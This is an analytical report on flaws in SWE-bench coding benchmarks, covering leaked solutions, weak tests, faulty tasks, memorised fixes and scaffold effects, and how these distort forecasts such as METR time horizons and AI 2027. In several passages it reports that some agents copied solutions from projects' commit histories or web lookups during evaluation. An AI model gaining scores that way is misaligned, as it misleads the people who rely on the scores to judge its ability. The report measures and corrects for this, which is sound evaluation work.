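The new version makes published scores easier to confuse. Morph notes that anyone who downloads Pro with the default settings now gets the 642 repaired tasks, but Anthropic reported 89.9% on the original version for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5. This does not show that Opus 5.5 is worse than Opus 5, which scored 99.4%, because the two scores come from different versions.

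Agents still do much worse on larger jobs than on Pro's well-specified tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) presents 20 tasks on which agents use an average of 27.2 million tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them. On *SWE-Bench ProMax*, which tests large-scale reorganisation of code in several languages, the best model solved 41.2%. These benchmarks may have faults of their own, and some of the newest models may do better.

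## How much of the reported progress survives

Between August 2024 and April 2026, reported scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 93.9%. Most corrections lower these scores, but they don't necessarily shrink the rise by the same amount. If a flaw adds ten points to every agent's score, correcting it leaves the gain from one agent to the next unchanged. A flaw distorts the gain only if it affects later agents' scores more or less than earlier ones.

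The table gives a measured correction for each flaw. Its last row comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which applied a stricter standard than correctness. Asterisks mark values calculated from the studies' figures.

| Flaw | Effect on score | Models and task set | Before and after correction | Level or rate of gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
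| Leaked solutions | Raises it | SWE-agent with GPT-4, Verified | 22.4% to 15.0%* | Level, mostly for weak agents | Aleithan and colleagues |
| Weak tests (all developer tests run) | Raises it | CodeStory, Verified | 62.2% to 57.0% | Level | Wang and colleagues |
| Weak tests (new tests added) | Raises it | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, Verified | 78.8% to 62.2% | Both | Yu, Cao and colleagues |
| Tests that reject correct patches | Lowers it | Any agent, Verified | No regraded score; at most 16.4 points higher* | Both, mostly near the top | OpenAI |
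| Faulty tasks in Pro | Lowers it | GPT-5.6 Sol, original and repaired Pro | 64.6% to 95.5%, in different setups | Both, mostly near the top | Scale AI |
| Run-time retrieval | Raises it | Claude Opus 4.8, Multilingual | 91.2% to 82.0% | Both, for Claude models | Jain |
| Memorised fixes and familiar code | Raises it | GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% to 36.2% | Level; effect on rate unknown | Chen and colleagues |
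| Code that maintainers would reject | Raises it | Five models, 95 Verified tasks | About 58% to 33%* | Level; effect on rate uncertain | METR |

The size of some of these corrections depends on the limits of the run as well as on the flaw. When Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories, DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only 6.0 points, but it took about 100 actions per task instead of 46. It spent more than 80% of the extra actions finding its way around the code. The experiment allowed 250 actions per task, and a tighter limit might well have lowered its score further.

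### Why the corrections do not add up

Some passes are affected by more than one flaw, so subtracting each correction separately would count them twice. Aleithan and colleagues removed both the leaked and the badly tested passes from SWE-agent's results on Verified, which lowered its score from 22.4% to 10.0%. This may remove too many passes, because in Aleithan's later experiment AutoCodeRover still solved 61% of leaked tasks without the leak. If SWE-agent had done equally well, it would have lost about 14 of its 37 leaked passes, and its corrected score would be 14.5%.

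Some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected were incorrect, so subtracting both these rejections and the weak-test correction from an agent's score would count some bugs twice.

One flaw can also mask the effect of another. A model that has memorised a fix may score just as well when an evaluator blocks web access, because it can recall what it would otherwise have looked up. The drop in score without web access then understates how often the agent had outside knowledge of the answer.

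False failures lower the score, but the tasks that cause them overlap with those that models have memorised. Giving GPT-5.2 credit for all 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty would probably count some of them twice, because the model had already passed 31 nearly impossible tasks, perhaps from memory.

The share of flawed tasks does not show how many points an agent gained from them, because an agent gains from a weak test only if it submits a wrong patch that the test misses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work that agents can pass 5.3% of Verified tasks without fixing the issue. That figure comes from the work on UTBoost, in which Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Yet UTBoost's new tests lowered the scores of the 30 leading agents by only 0.7 points on average, according to Yu, Cao and colleagues.

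### A formula for the two grading errors

It is possible to correct for false passes and false failures together. Let S be the score and t the share of tasks the agent really solves. Let a be the share of unsolved tasks on which a wrong patch passes, and b the share of solved tasks on which the tests reject a correct patch. Then

S = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

The first term counts correct patches that pass, and the second counts wrong patches that pass. Solving for t gives

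t = (S − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose an agent correctly solves 70% of the tasks, and the tests accept 20% of wrong patches and reject 10% of correct ones. The agent scores 69%, of which 63 points come from correct patches and 6 from wrong ones. The score is almost right, even though the tests gave the wrong verdict on 13% of the tasks.

With the same error rates, a weaker agent that solves 20% of the tasks scores 18% plus 16%, or 34%. The true difference between the two agents is 50 points, but their scores differ by only 35. Constant error rates therefore make progress look slower than it is. Scores exaggerate progress only if a rises, or b falls, by enough from one agent to the next.

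The false-pass rate seems to have risen a lot. If we ignore false failures, SWE-agent with GPT-4 correctly solved 17.4% of Verified and passed another 5.0% with wrong patches, or 6% of the tasks it didn't solve. TRAE correctly solved 62.2% and passed another 16.6% with wrong patches, or 44% of the tasks it didn't solve. Just over a fifth of each agent's passing patches were wrong, but TRAE's false-pass rate was higher because it had far more passes and far fewer unsolved tasks.

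An evaluator therefore can't measure a on one agent and apply it to another. With a at 44%, the formula would give SWE-agent a negative solve rate. It is safer to use f, the share of passing patches that are wrong, which most of the studies report and which varies less between these two agents:

t = S(1 − f) / (1 − b)

If the same fraction of each agent's passes are false and no correct solutions are marked as failures, the real gain between two agents is smaller than the reported gain by that fraction. Studies of weak tests suggest the fraction is between 10% and 20%, so 80–90% of the reported gain would survive.

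### Removing the wrong patches

The next three calculations use published figures, but the arithmetic is not from the studies.

Removing the 25 patches that Aleithan and colleagues judged incorrect or incomplete lowers SWE-agent's score on Verified from 22.4% to 17.4%. The stricter SWE-ABS tests lower TRAE's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. (Applying the average rejection rate for all 30 agents would give about 63%.) The gain between the two agents falls from 56.4 points to 44.8, which is 79% of the reported gain.

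The results that Yu, Cao and colleagues report for models in one simple scaffold lead to nearly the same estimate, even though the two corrections use different methods (reading patches and running new tests). GPT-4o's score fell from 23.2% to 16.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 74.4% to 58.0%. The gain between them shrinks from 51.2 percentage points to 41.2, so about 80% of it remains.

All of that loss comes from the earlier part of the period, between GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, where the gain falls from 41.6 points to 29.0. Between Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain grows from 9.6 to 12.2. A difference of two or three points is 10 to 15 tasks, so the growth may be chance, but there is no sign that weak tests exaggerated the later gain.

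The size of the correction depends on how thoroughly one looks for errors. The first batch of SWE-ABS tests lowered the 30 leading agents' scores by 10.3 points on average, and the full procedure lowered them by 14.6. A more thorough search might find more wrong patches. But the average drop is 11.2 points if the 53 tasks whose new tests were initially too strict are excluded.

### Adding back the unfair failures

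TRAE may also have written correct patches that failed the original tests. OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of Verified. If TRAE solved all 82 and the tests rejected every patch, its corrected score would rise from 62.2% to 78.6%, almost exactly its original score.

This is an upper bound for the faults that OpenAI found. TRAE is unlikely to have solved all 82 tasks, and it may have passed some of them, in which case the calculation counts those twice.

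A more moderate assumption is that the agent solved the faulty tasks about as often as the others, but the tests rejected all of its correct patches for them. Then b is 16.4%, and the second formula gives 62.2 / 0.836, or 74.4%. TRAE's true solve rate is therefore probably between 62% and 79%, with the reported 78.8% at the top of the range.

The same correction adds much less to a weak agent's score, because a weak agent would have failed most of these tasks anyway. Under the moderate assumption, SWE-agent rises from 17.4% to 20.8%. The gain from SWE-agent to TRAE is then 53.6 points, or 95% of the reported gain, so the two grading errors largely cancel in the gain as well as in TRAE's score. Memorisation would weaken this result, because an agent that has memorised a hidden requirement can pass a faulty task, which leaves fewer unfair failures to add back.

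### Closing the environment

Retrieval has a much larger effect on recent gains. Jain reports scores on SWE-bench Multilingual for runs with and without access to the web and the project's history. The table shows how much newer models gained over older ones in each case.

| Newer model against older | Effort | Gain in open runs | Gain in closed runs | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 against 4.6 | Maximum | 14.8 | 6.0 | 40% |
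| Claude Opus 4.7 against 4.6 | Maximum | 8.5 | 4.4 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 against 4.7 | Maximum | 6.4 | 1.6 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 against 4.6 | High | 7.0 | 4.0 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 | High | 0.5 | 1.4 | All of it |

At maximum effort, 40% of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 survives. The rest depended on the web or the repository's history, though some of that help may have been legitimate. Jain gives no margins of error, and the smallest gains in the table could be noise.

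Retrieval also exaggerates the benefit of raising a model's effort setting. Opus 4.8 scored 11.7 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort in open runs, but only 7.7 points higher in closed ones.

Closing the environment can widen the gap between models. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 led Cursor's Composer 2.5 by 12.4 points in open runs and by 19.0 in closed ones, because Composer had relied on retrieval even more than Opus did. Assuming that retrieval inflated both scores equally would therefore have understated Opus's lead.

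Jain notes that Cursor used copies of the environments made before the SWE-bench team repaired them, so an evaluator with updated copies would probably have seen less copying from the repository's history.

### What scaffolds contributed

Better scaffolds raise scores without any change to the model. The resulting system fixes more bugs and is more useful, so the gain isn't a grading error, but it can be mistaken for progress in language models.

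Scaffolds had a very large effect on scores in the benchmark's first year. On SWE-bench Lite, replacing an early scaffold with a later one, CodeR, raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 28.3%, according to OpenAI. The best entry on Lite had reached 43% by August 2024, so scaffolds could account for well over half of the rise from 2.7%.

Better models account for most of the later rise. The SWE-bench team runs many models with one simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model work through shell commands. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new round of these runs because the scores did not come from the AI companies themselves. The 51.2-point gain from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 comes from this kind of run, so more elaborate scaffolds did not contribute to it.

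Yu, Cao and colleagues collected leaderboard results that show elaborate scaffolds still help. The table compares each model's score in the simple scaffold with the highest score among the leading entries that name the model. The last two columns give the difference in points.

| Model | Simple scaffold | Best elaborate scaffold | Difference on original tests | Difference on SWE-ABS tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
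| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 76.8% | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 74.4% | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | 8.6 |

On the original tests, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold seems to shrink as models improve. The advantage is larger on the stricter tests for every model, and more than twice as large for the two newest. This may be because elaborate scaffolds often make the model check its work or compare several attempts, which can catch mistakes that the original tests miss. The comparison is rough because the runs may have used different effort settings.

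Changes to an evaluator's setup can also look like progress. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits, then reran key models. It reports that performance improved significantly, but its page gives no before-and-after scores for individual models. Because all three things changed together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out the older runs. Combining the old and new results in one series would show a jump that didn't come from new models.

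The scores developers report for their own models can have a similar advantage. CAIS (the Center for AI Safety) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models did better on SWE-bench Pro in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, than in a scaffold that offered only a terminal. Comparing a company's score from its own scaffold with a rival's score from a plain one therefore favours the company.

### The rise of 2024 and 2025

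Most of the large rise in Verified scores survives. Correcting for weak tests leaves about four fifths of it, and adding back the unfair failures raises that share. Retrieval can explain very little of the rise, because CAISI's review of 2025 models found almost no Verified runs that succeeded by copying a later fix.

Memorisation could account for more of the reported gain. Among the models that attempted all of Verified, disguising the repositories lowered scores by at most 11.2 points. If the later agent gained that much from memory and the 2024 agent gained nothing, the corrected gain of 44.8 points would fall to 33.6, or 60% of the reported gain. This estimate is pessimistic, because the 2024 agent's model had probably seen the repositories too, and the disguise also makes code harder to navigate.

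Maintainers' decisions suggest a similar reduction, but with much more uncertainty. METR's central estimate is that the share of tasks with a mergeable patch rose about two thirds as fast as the automated score, though the two may have risen at the same rate. METR also tried a lower standard, counting any passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the models' scores were still only about half their automated scores and rose about 10 points a year more slowly. Requests for a few finishing touches therefore don't explain the whole gap.

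### The last points on Verified

Much less of the later rise is well supported, although weak tests are not the main reason. In the simple scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.4 points higher than GPT-5 on both the original and the stricter tests, which is good evidence of a real improvement in late 2025.

The best score rose from 80.9% in February 2026 to 93.9% in April, a gain of about 65 tasks, but much of that gain may have come from faulty tasks. If the earlier model had passed none of the 82 tasks OpenAI identified as faulty, it had already solved all but about 14 of the other 418, so at least 51 of the 65 new passes were on faulty tasks. If it had passed 31 of the faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have, at least 20 of the new passes were on faulty tasks.

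So at a minimum, between about a third and four fifths of that gain came from tasks that OpenAI thought no agent could fairly be expected to pass. Agents could have passed them through better guessing, memory or lookups. Blocking network access and removing repository history from after the issue would at least rule out lookups. Epoch AI's current setup does both, so its scores are safer for comparing recent models than scores from runs without these restrictions.

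### The open runs of 2026

Scores from open runs in 2026 are poor evidence of how much models have improved at fixing bugs. Less than half of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 at maximum effort remained in closed runs, and that share varied greatly depending on the models compared and the effort setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

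Closed scores on the original Pro, by contrast, can be too low. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, close to the limit of about 77% that OpenAI's audit implies for an agent with no outside knowledge of the faulty tasks. That score may therefore understate how well it can program and hide some of its improvement over older models. After Scale repaired the tasks and blocked the web, several newer models solved more than 95% of them.

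Developers still report scores on the original tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 9.9 points in Morph's list of those scores. Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on the same benchmark when Cursor closed the environment, so retrieval could explain the whole lead if the runs were open. Testing this would require closed runs of both models on the same version of the tasks.

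## What the flaws do to trend extrapolations

People have also used SWE-bench scores to estimate how fast AI agents are improving and when they will reach a given level of skill. Errors that hardly affect a comparison between two agents can greatly distort these forecasts, because forecasters extend the trend well beyond the data.

### A doubling time of 70 days

In March 2025, METR proposed measuring progress by an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task the agent completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it.

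Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated time horizons from 170 tasks, most of which people had also completed against the clock. They fitted a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, which is 50% when t equals h. On these tasks, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or every 143 days counting only models from 2024.

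To check the result, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 51 minutes on Verified. If time horizons had kept doubling every 70 days from there, they would have reached a working month (167 hours) around May 2026, about three years earlier than METR's central estimate of mid-2029 from its own tasks.

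Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time estimates were inaccurate. OpenAI's reviewers had sorted the Verified tasks only into broad time bands, so the analysis used one typical value for each band. METR then paid people to do six of the tasks.

| Reviewers' band | Value used in the analysis | Average time people took |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (four tasks) |
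| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (two tasks) |

The easy tasks took about eight times as long as the analysis assumed, while the harder ones took about as long as it assumed. Weak models solve mostly easy tasks, so the analysis greatly underestimated their time horizons. Its estimates for stronger models were more accurate, which made progress look faster than it was.

| Model | Time horizon on METR's tasks | Time horizon on Verified |
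|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

By a rough calculation, this could explain most of the discrepancy. From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon doubled 5.4 times on Verified and 2.2 times on METR's tasks. Multiplying GPT-4's figure on Verified by 8.4 (the error in the easiest band) and o1's by 1.1 (the error in the harder one) reduces the 5.4 doublings to 2.5. But this correction is based on only six tasks, and METR timed nobody on tasks in the band from 15 minutes to an hour, which contains half the benchmark. The Verified results also came from SWE-bench's public collection of submissions, so better scaffolds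 may have contributed to the rise.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) again includes Verified, this time in a comparison of nine benchmarks. It warns that the trend is fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths, and that many leaderboards mix scaffolds in ways that may make models impossible to compare.

In 2026, the main estimates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still come from METR's own set of over a hundred software tasks. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. A forum post about METR's update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts it at about 3.5 months for the most recent models. The doubling time has therefore shortened, but not to the 70 days suggested by the Verified results.

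### Two forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI could automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the best actual score, 74.5%.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

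Verified was only one of 15 quantitative predictions, so this estimate doesn't depend heavily on it. Coding time horizons did better, at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model. They were at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the project's originally published graph, but that graph contained an error.

The other forecast comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the best score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some participants expected rapid gains because AI companies were working specifically to raise this score. Others pointed out that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve.

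Epoch AI finds the shortfall slightly puzzling and doubts that faulty tasks had capped scores at about 80%. It cites the estimate that only 5–10% of tasks are faulty, and adds that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in its own runs.

But OpenAI's audit found more faulty tasks than that estimate allows. The 87% also combines the successes of many models, including any lucky guesses and remembered fixes, so one model might not match it. Even that figure is slightly below the median forecast.

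Verified was the only benchmark in the survey where the median forecast was too high, which also suggests that something specific to Verified held the score back. On the four other benchmarks, which covered machine-learning research, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics, the results exceeded the median forecast, slightly on two and by more than ten points on the other two.

A ceiling on the score could explain this. o3 scored 71.7% shortly before 2025, leaving 28.3% of the tasks unsolved. A forecast of 88% meant that models would solve 58% of those. But if the highest fair score was 83.6%, as OpenAI's audit implies, only 11.9 points were left to gain. Gaining 58% of them would have raised the score to 78.6%, a little less than the actual result. The forecasters may therefore have been about right about the models' progress but overestimated the highest fair score.

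*AI 2027* forecast too high a score, and the ceiling explains only part of the error. The forecast implied that agents would solve 46% of the remaining tasks within a few months. Closing the same share of the gap to a ceiling of 83.6% would have given a score of 77.4%, still about three points above the actual one.

### The effect on a combined index

SWE-bench Verified is also one of 59 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The index puts models on a single scale of general capability, so that forecasters can follow progress even after individual benchmarks stop being useful.

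Flaws in one benchmark probably have little effect on the index's overall trend. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the most informative benchmarks get the most weight. If the leading models all score about the same on Verified, it contributes little to the differences between their index scores. The Verified scores also come from Epoch AI's own runs, which block web access and remove each project's later history.

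Verified can matter more for an individual model, because a model needs only four benchmark scores to be included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that describes the method, also states that its estimates are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

Epoch AI adjusts scores for known error rates by treating the highest achievable score as 100%. This is hard to do for Verified because its error rate is disputed. A score of 80.9% becomes 85% if 5% of tasks are impossible, and 97% if 16.4% are. The second adjustment would turn the 93.9% reported for Claude Mythos Preview into 112%, so it can't be right for every model.

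Combining benchmarks also doesn't remove errors they share. If developers train their models to do well on many of the same benchmarks, the index will overestimate those models, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### Four distortions

The flaws in SWE-bench change a trend in different ways, and correcting for one of them can leave the others in place.

| Distortion | Effect on the trend | Example |
|---|---|---|
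| The same share of every agent's passes is false | Scores are too high, but proportional growth is right | Weak tests, approximately |
| The error grows as agents improve | The curve is too steep | Looking up fixes during the test |
| Some tasks are impossible to pass fairly | Progress seems to stop | Tests that require hidden details |
| The task set or scaffold changes | The score jumps without a new model | The move from Full to Verified |

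If the same share of every agent's passes is false, the scores show the right growth rate but overstate the gain in points. Suppose that share is a fifth. If the score doubles from 30% to 60%, the share of tasks that agents really solve also doubles, from 24% to 48%, so the measured gain is 30 points and the real gain is 24. The error matters more for forecasting when agents will solve nearly all the tasks, because an agent that scores 100% would still get a fifth of them wrong.

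**The error grows with ability.** In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual at maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 63% of the gap between Opus 4.6's score and 100%. When the models had no access to the web or the project's history, the figure was 25%. A forecaster who assumed that the next model would close the same share of the remaining gap would predict a score of 96.7% from the runs with access, but only 86.5% from the runs without it.

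An error in the time estimates, rather than in the grading, also made the curve behind METR's doubling time on Verified too steep, because the error was largest for the weakest models.

The same rise in scores can mean modest or very fast progress, depending on how far flawed tasks lower the highest achievable score. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. If agents can solve every task, this gain eliminated 24% of the remaining failures (6.0 of 25.1 points). If the ceiling is 83.6%, it eliminated 69% of the failures that agents could still fix (6.0 of 8.7 points).

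The effect on time horizons is even larger. METR's method for estimating a time horizon from a single overall score assumes that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The next table applies this method to the two scores, using the reviewers' time bands. The second column assumes that the impossible tasks are spread evenly across those bands.

| | No ceiling | Ceiling of 83.6% |
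|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at a score of 74.9% | 1.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Time horizon at a score of 80.9% | 1.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Implied doubling time | About 9 months | Under 3 months |

None of these time horizons is a good estimate of what the models could do. METR warns that the method can be badly wrong for time horizons far from the benchmark's typical task length, and almost no task in Verified takes as long as 22 hours. But the calculation shows how unreliable the trend is near the top of the scale, where an assumption about 82 tasks can cut the doubling time to a third.

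If the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are counted as solvable, the ceiling is 89.8%, and the six-point rise removed 40% of the remaining failures.

**Changes of task set or scaffold.** GPT-4o's score roughly doubled when OpenAI moved from Full to Verified with the same model. Changing the scaffold can have a similar effect. Brand and Denain measured 33% on Verified for DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold. Scores on Verified rose by about 2.7 points a month between August 2024 and February 2026, so this gap of about 25 points equals about nine months of progress.

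Faulty tasks slowed the rise in Verified scores as they approached 80%, and memorised fixes or lookups may then have helped agents pass some of those tasks. Anyone who fits one smooth curve to the whole series would be treating both the slowdown and the later rise as changes in ability.

### The slowdown of late 2025

OpenAI's audit traced many of the failures remaining in late 2025 to faulty tasks. A forecaster who didn't know this could easily have concluded from the scores at the time that AI agents were nearing their limit in programming.

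Other evidence from the same period points to continued progress. Time horizons on METR's own tasks kept growing quickly, and AI Futures Project found them roughly on pace while scores on SWE-bench Verified fell behind. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 also held up under stricter tests.

METR's maintainer study was too small to show whether mergeable patches also became more common. A problem with the benchmark explains the evidence much better than a halt in ability does, though some programming skills may have improved more slowly than others.

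The score of 93.9% in April 2026 shows that 80.9% was not a limit for AI agents. But at least a third of the gain probably came from tasks that OpenAI considered faulty, so it would be a mistake to read the whole jump as a sudden acceleration.

### What a score near 100% would mean

A nearly perfect score on Verified would not show that an agent could replace a software engineer, because the tasks are too small.

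| Reviewers' time estimate | Share of Verified | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Three tasks | Not given |

An agent could fail every task estimated to take more than an hour and still score 91%. The three longest tasks are worth only 0.6 percentage points. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganisation of existing code.

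Brand and Denain argue that a saturated score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. This is a significant ability, since METR's timings suggest that even the easy tasks can take a newcomer half an hour or more. But engineers also design systems, decide what to build, and work from vague requests.

Time horizons have a similar limitation. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, such as contractors, on tasks with clearer goals than most jobs have. It explains that an eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

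When METR timed people on issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A task that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

Kwa and colleagues also scored METR's tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as unclear scoring or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that trends on clean tasks can carry over to more realistic ones, even if the scores are too optimistic. However, few of the short tasks were very messy, and none of METR's tasks was a project lasting months.

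### What forecasters can still use

The most useful comparison would run old and new models on the same repaired tasks, with the same scaffold and limits, and without access to the web or the project's later history. Epoch AI's current runs on Verified meet most of these conditions but still include the faulty tasks.

Scale AI repaired many flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so running older models on the repaired version could show how quickly agents improved in the past. That version is less useful for predicting future progress because several of the newest models already score above 95% on it. Forecasters will need a harder benchmark, preferably one whose tasks several people have solved from the description alone.

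Results for individual tasks are much more useful than a single percentage. If someone later finds a faulty task, a forecaster can remove it from every model's results and recalculate the trend. The forecaster can also check whether agents still fail longer tasks more often than shorter ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR found that this relationship weakened as models approached the top score, so the models' time horizons could no longer be measured reliably.

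Forecasting questions should also specify how the test will be run. A question about "the best score on Verified" doesn't specify the number of tasks, the scaffold, the number of attempts or whether the agent can use the web. The baseline score can also be unclear. The AI Digest survey first gave a best score of 55% and updated its reference numbers several weeks later, after o3 scored 71.7%. Some participants therefore reasoned from the older figure.

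Maintainers reviewing patches can notice bugs that automated tests miss and accept solutions that the tests would reject. Their review is expensive, and METR's study of five models was too small to give a reliable trend. A larger study could give the same reviewers patches from old and new models in random order, so that changes in their standards wouldn't be mistaken for changes in the agents. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence.

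Some other measures don't use public bug fixes. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of METR's internal code changes, which the models could not have seen in training. AI Futures Project follows studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, although these have given very different results. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding productivity. The trial measured how long developers took, while the survey relied on people's impressions, so better tools may not explain the difference.

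Revenue is another indicator that faulty tests can't distort, though it also depends on prices and how quickly customers adopt the products. The forecasters who overestimated the Verified score expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much. Anyone who looked only at Verified that year would have thought AI was falling short of expectations.
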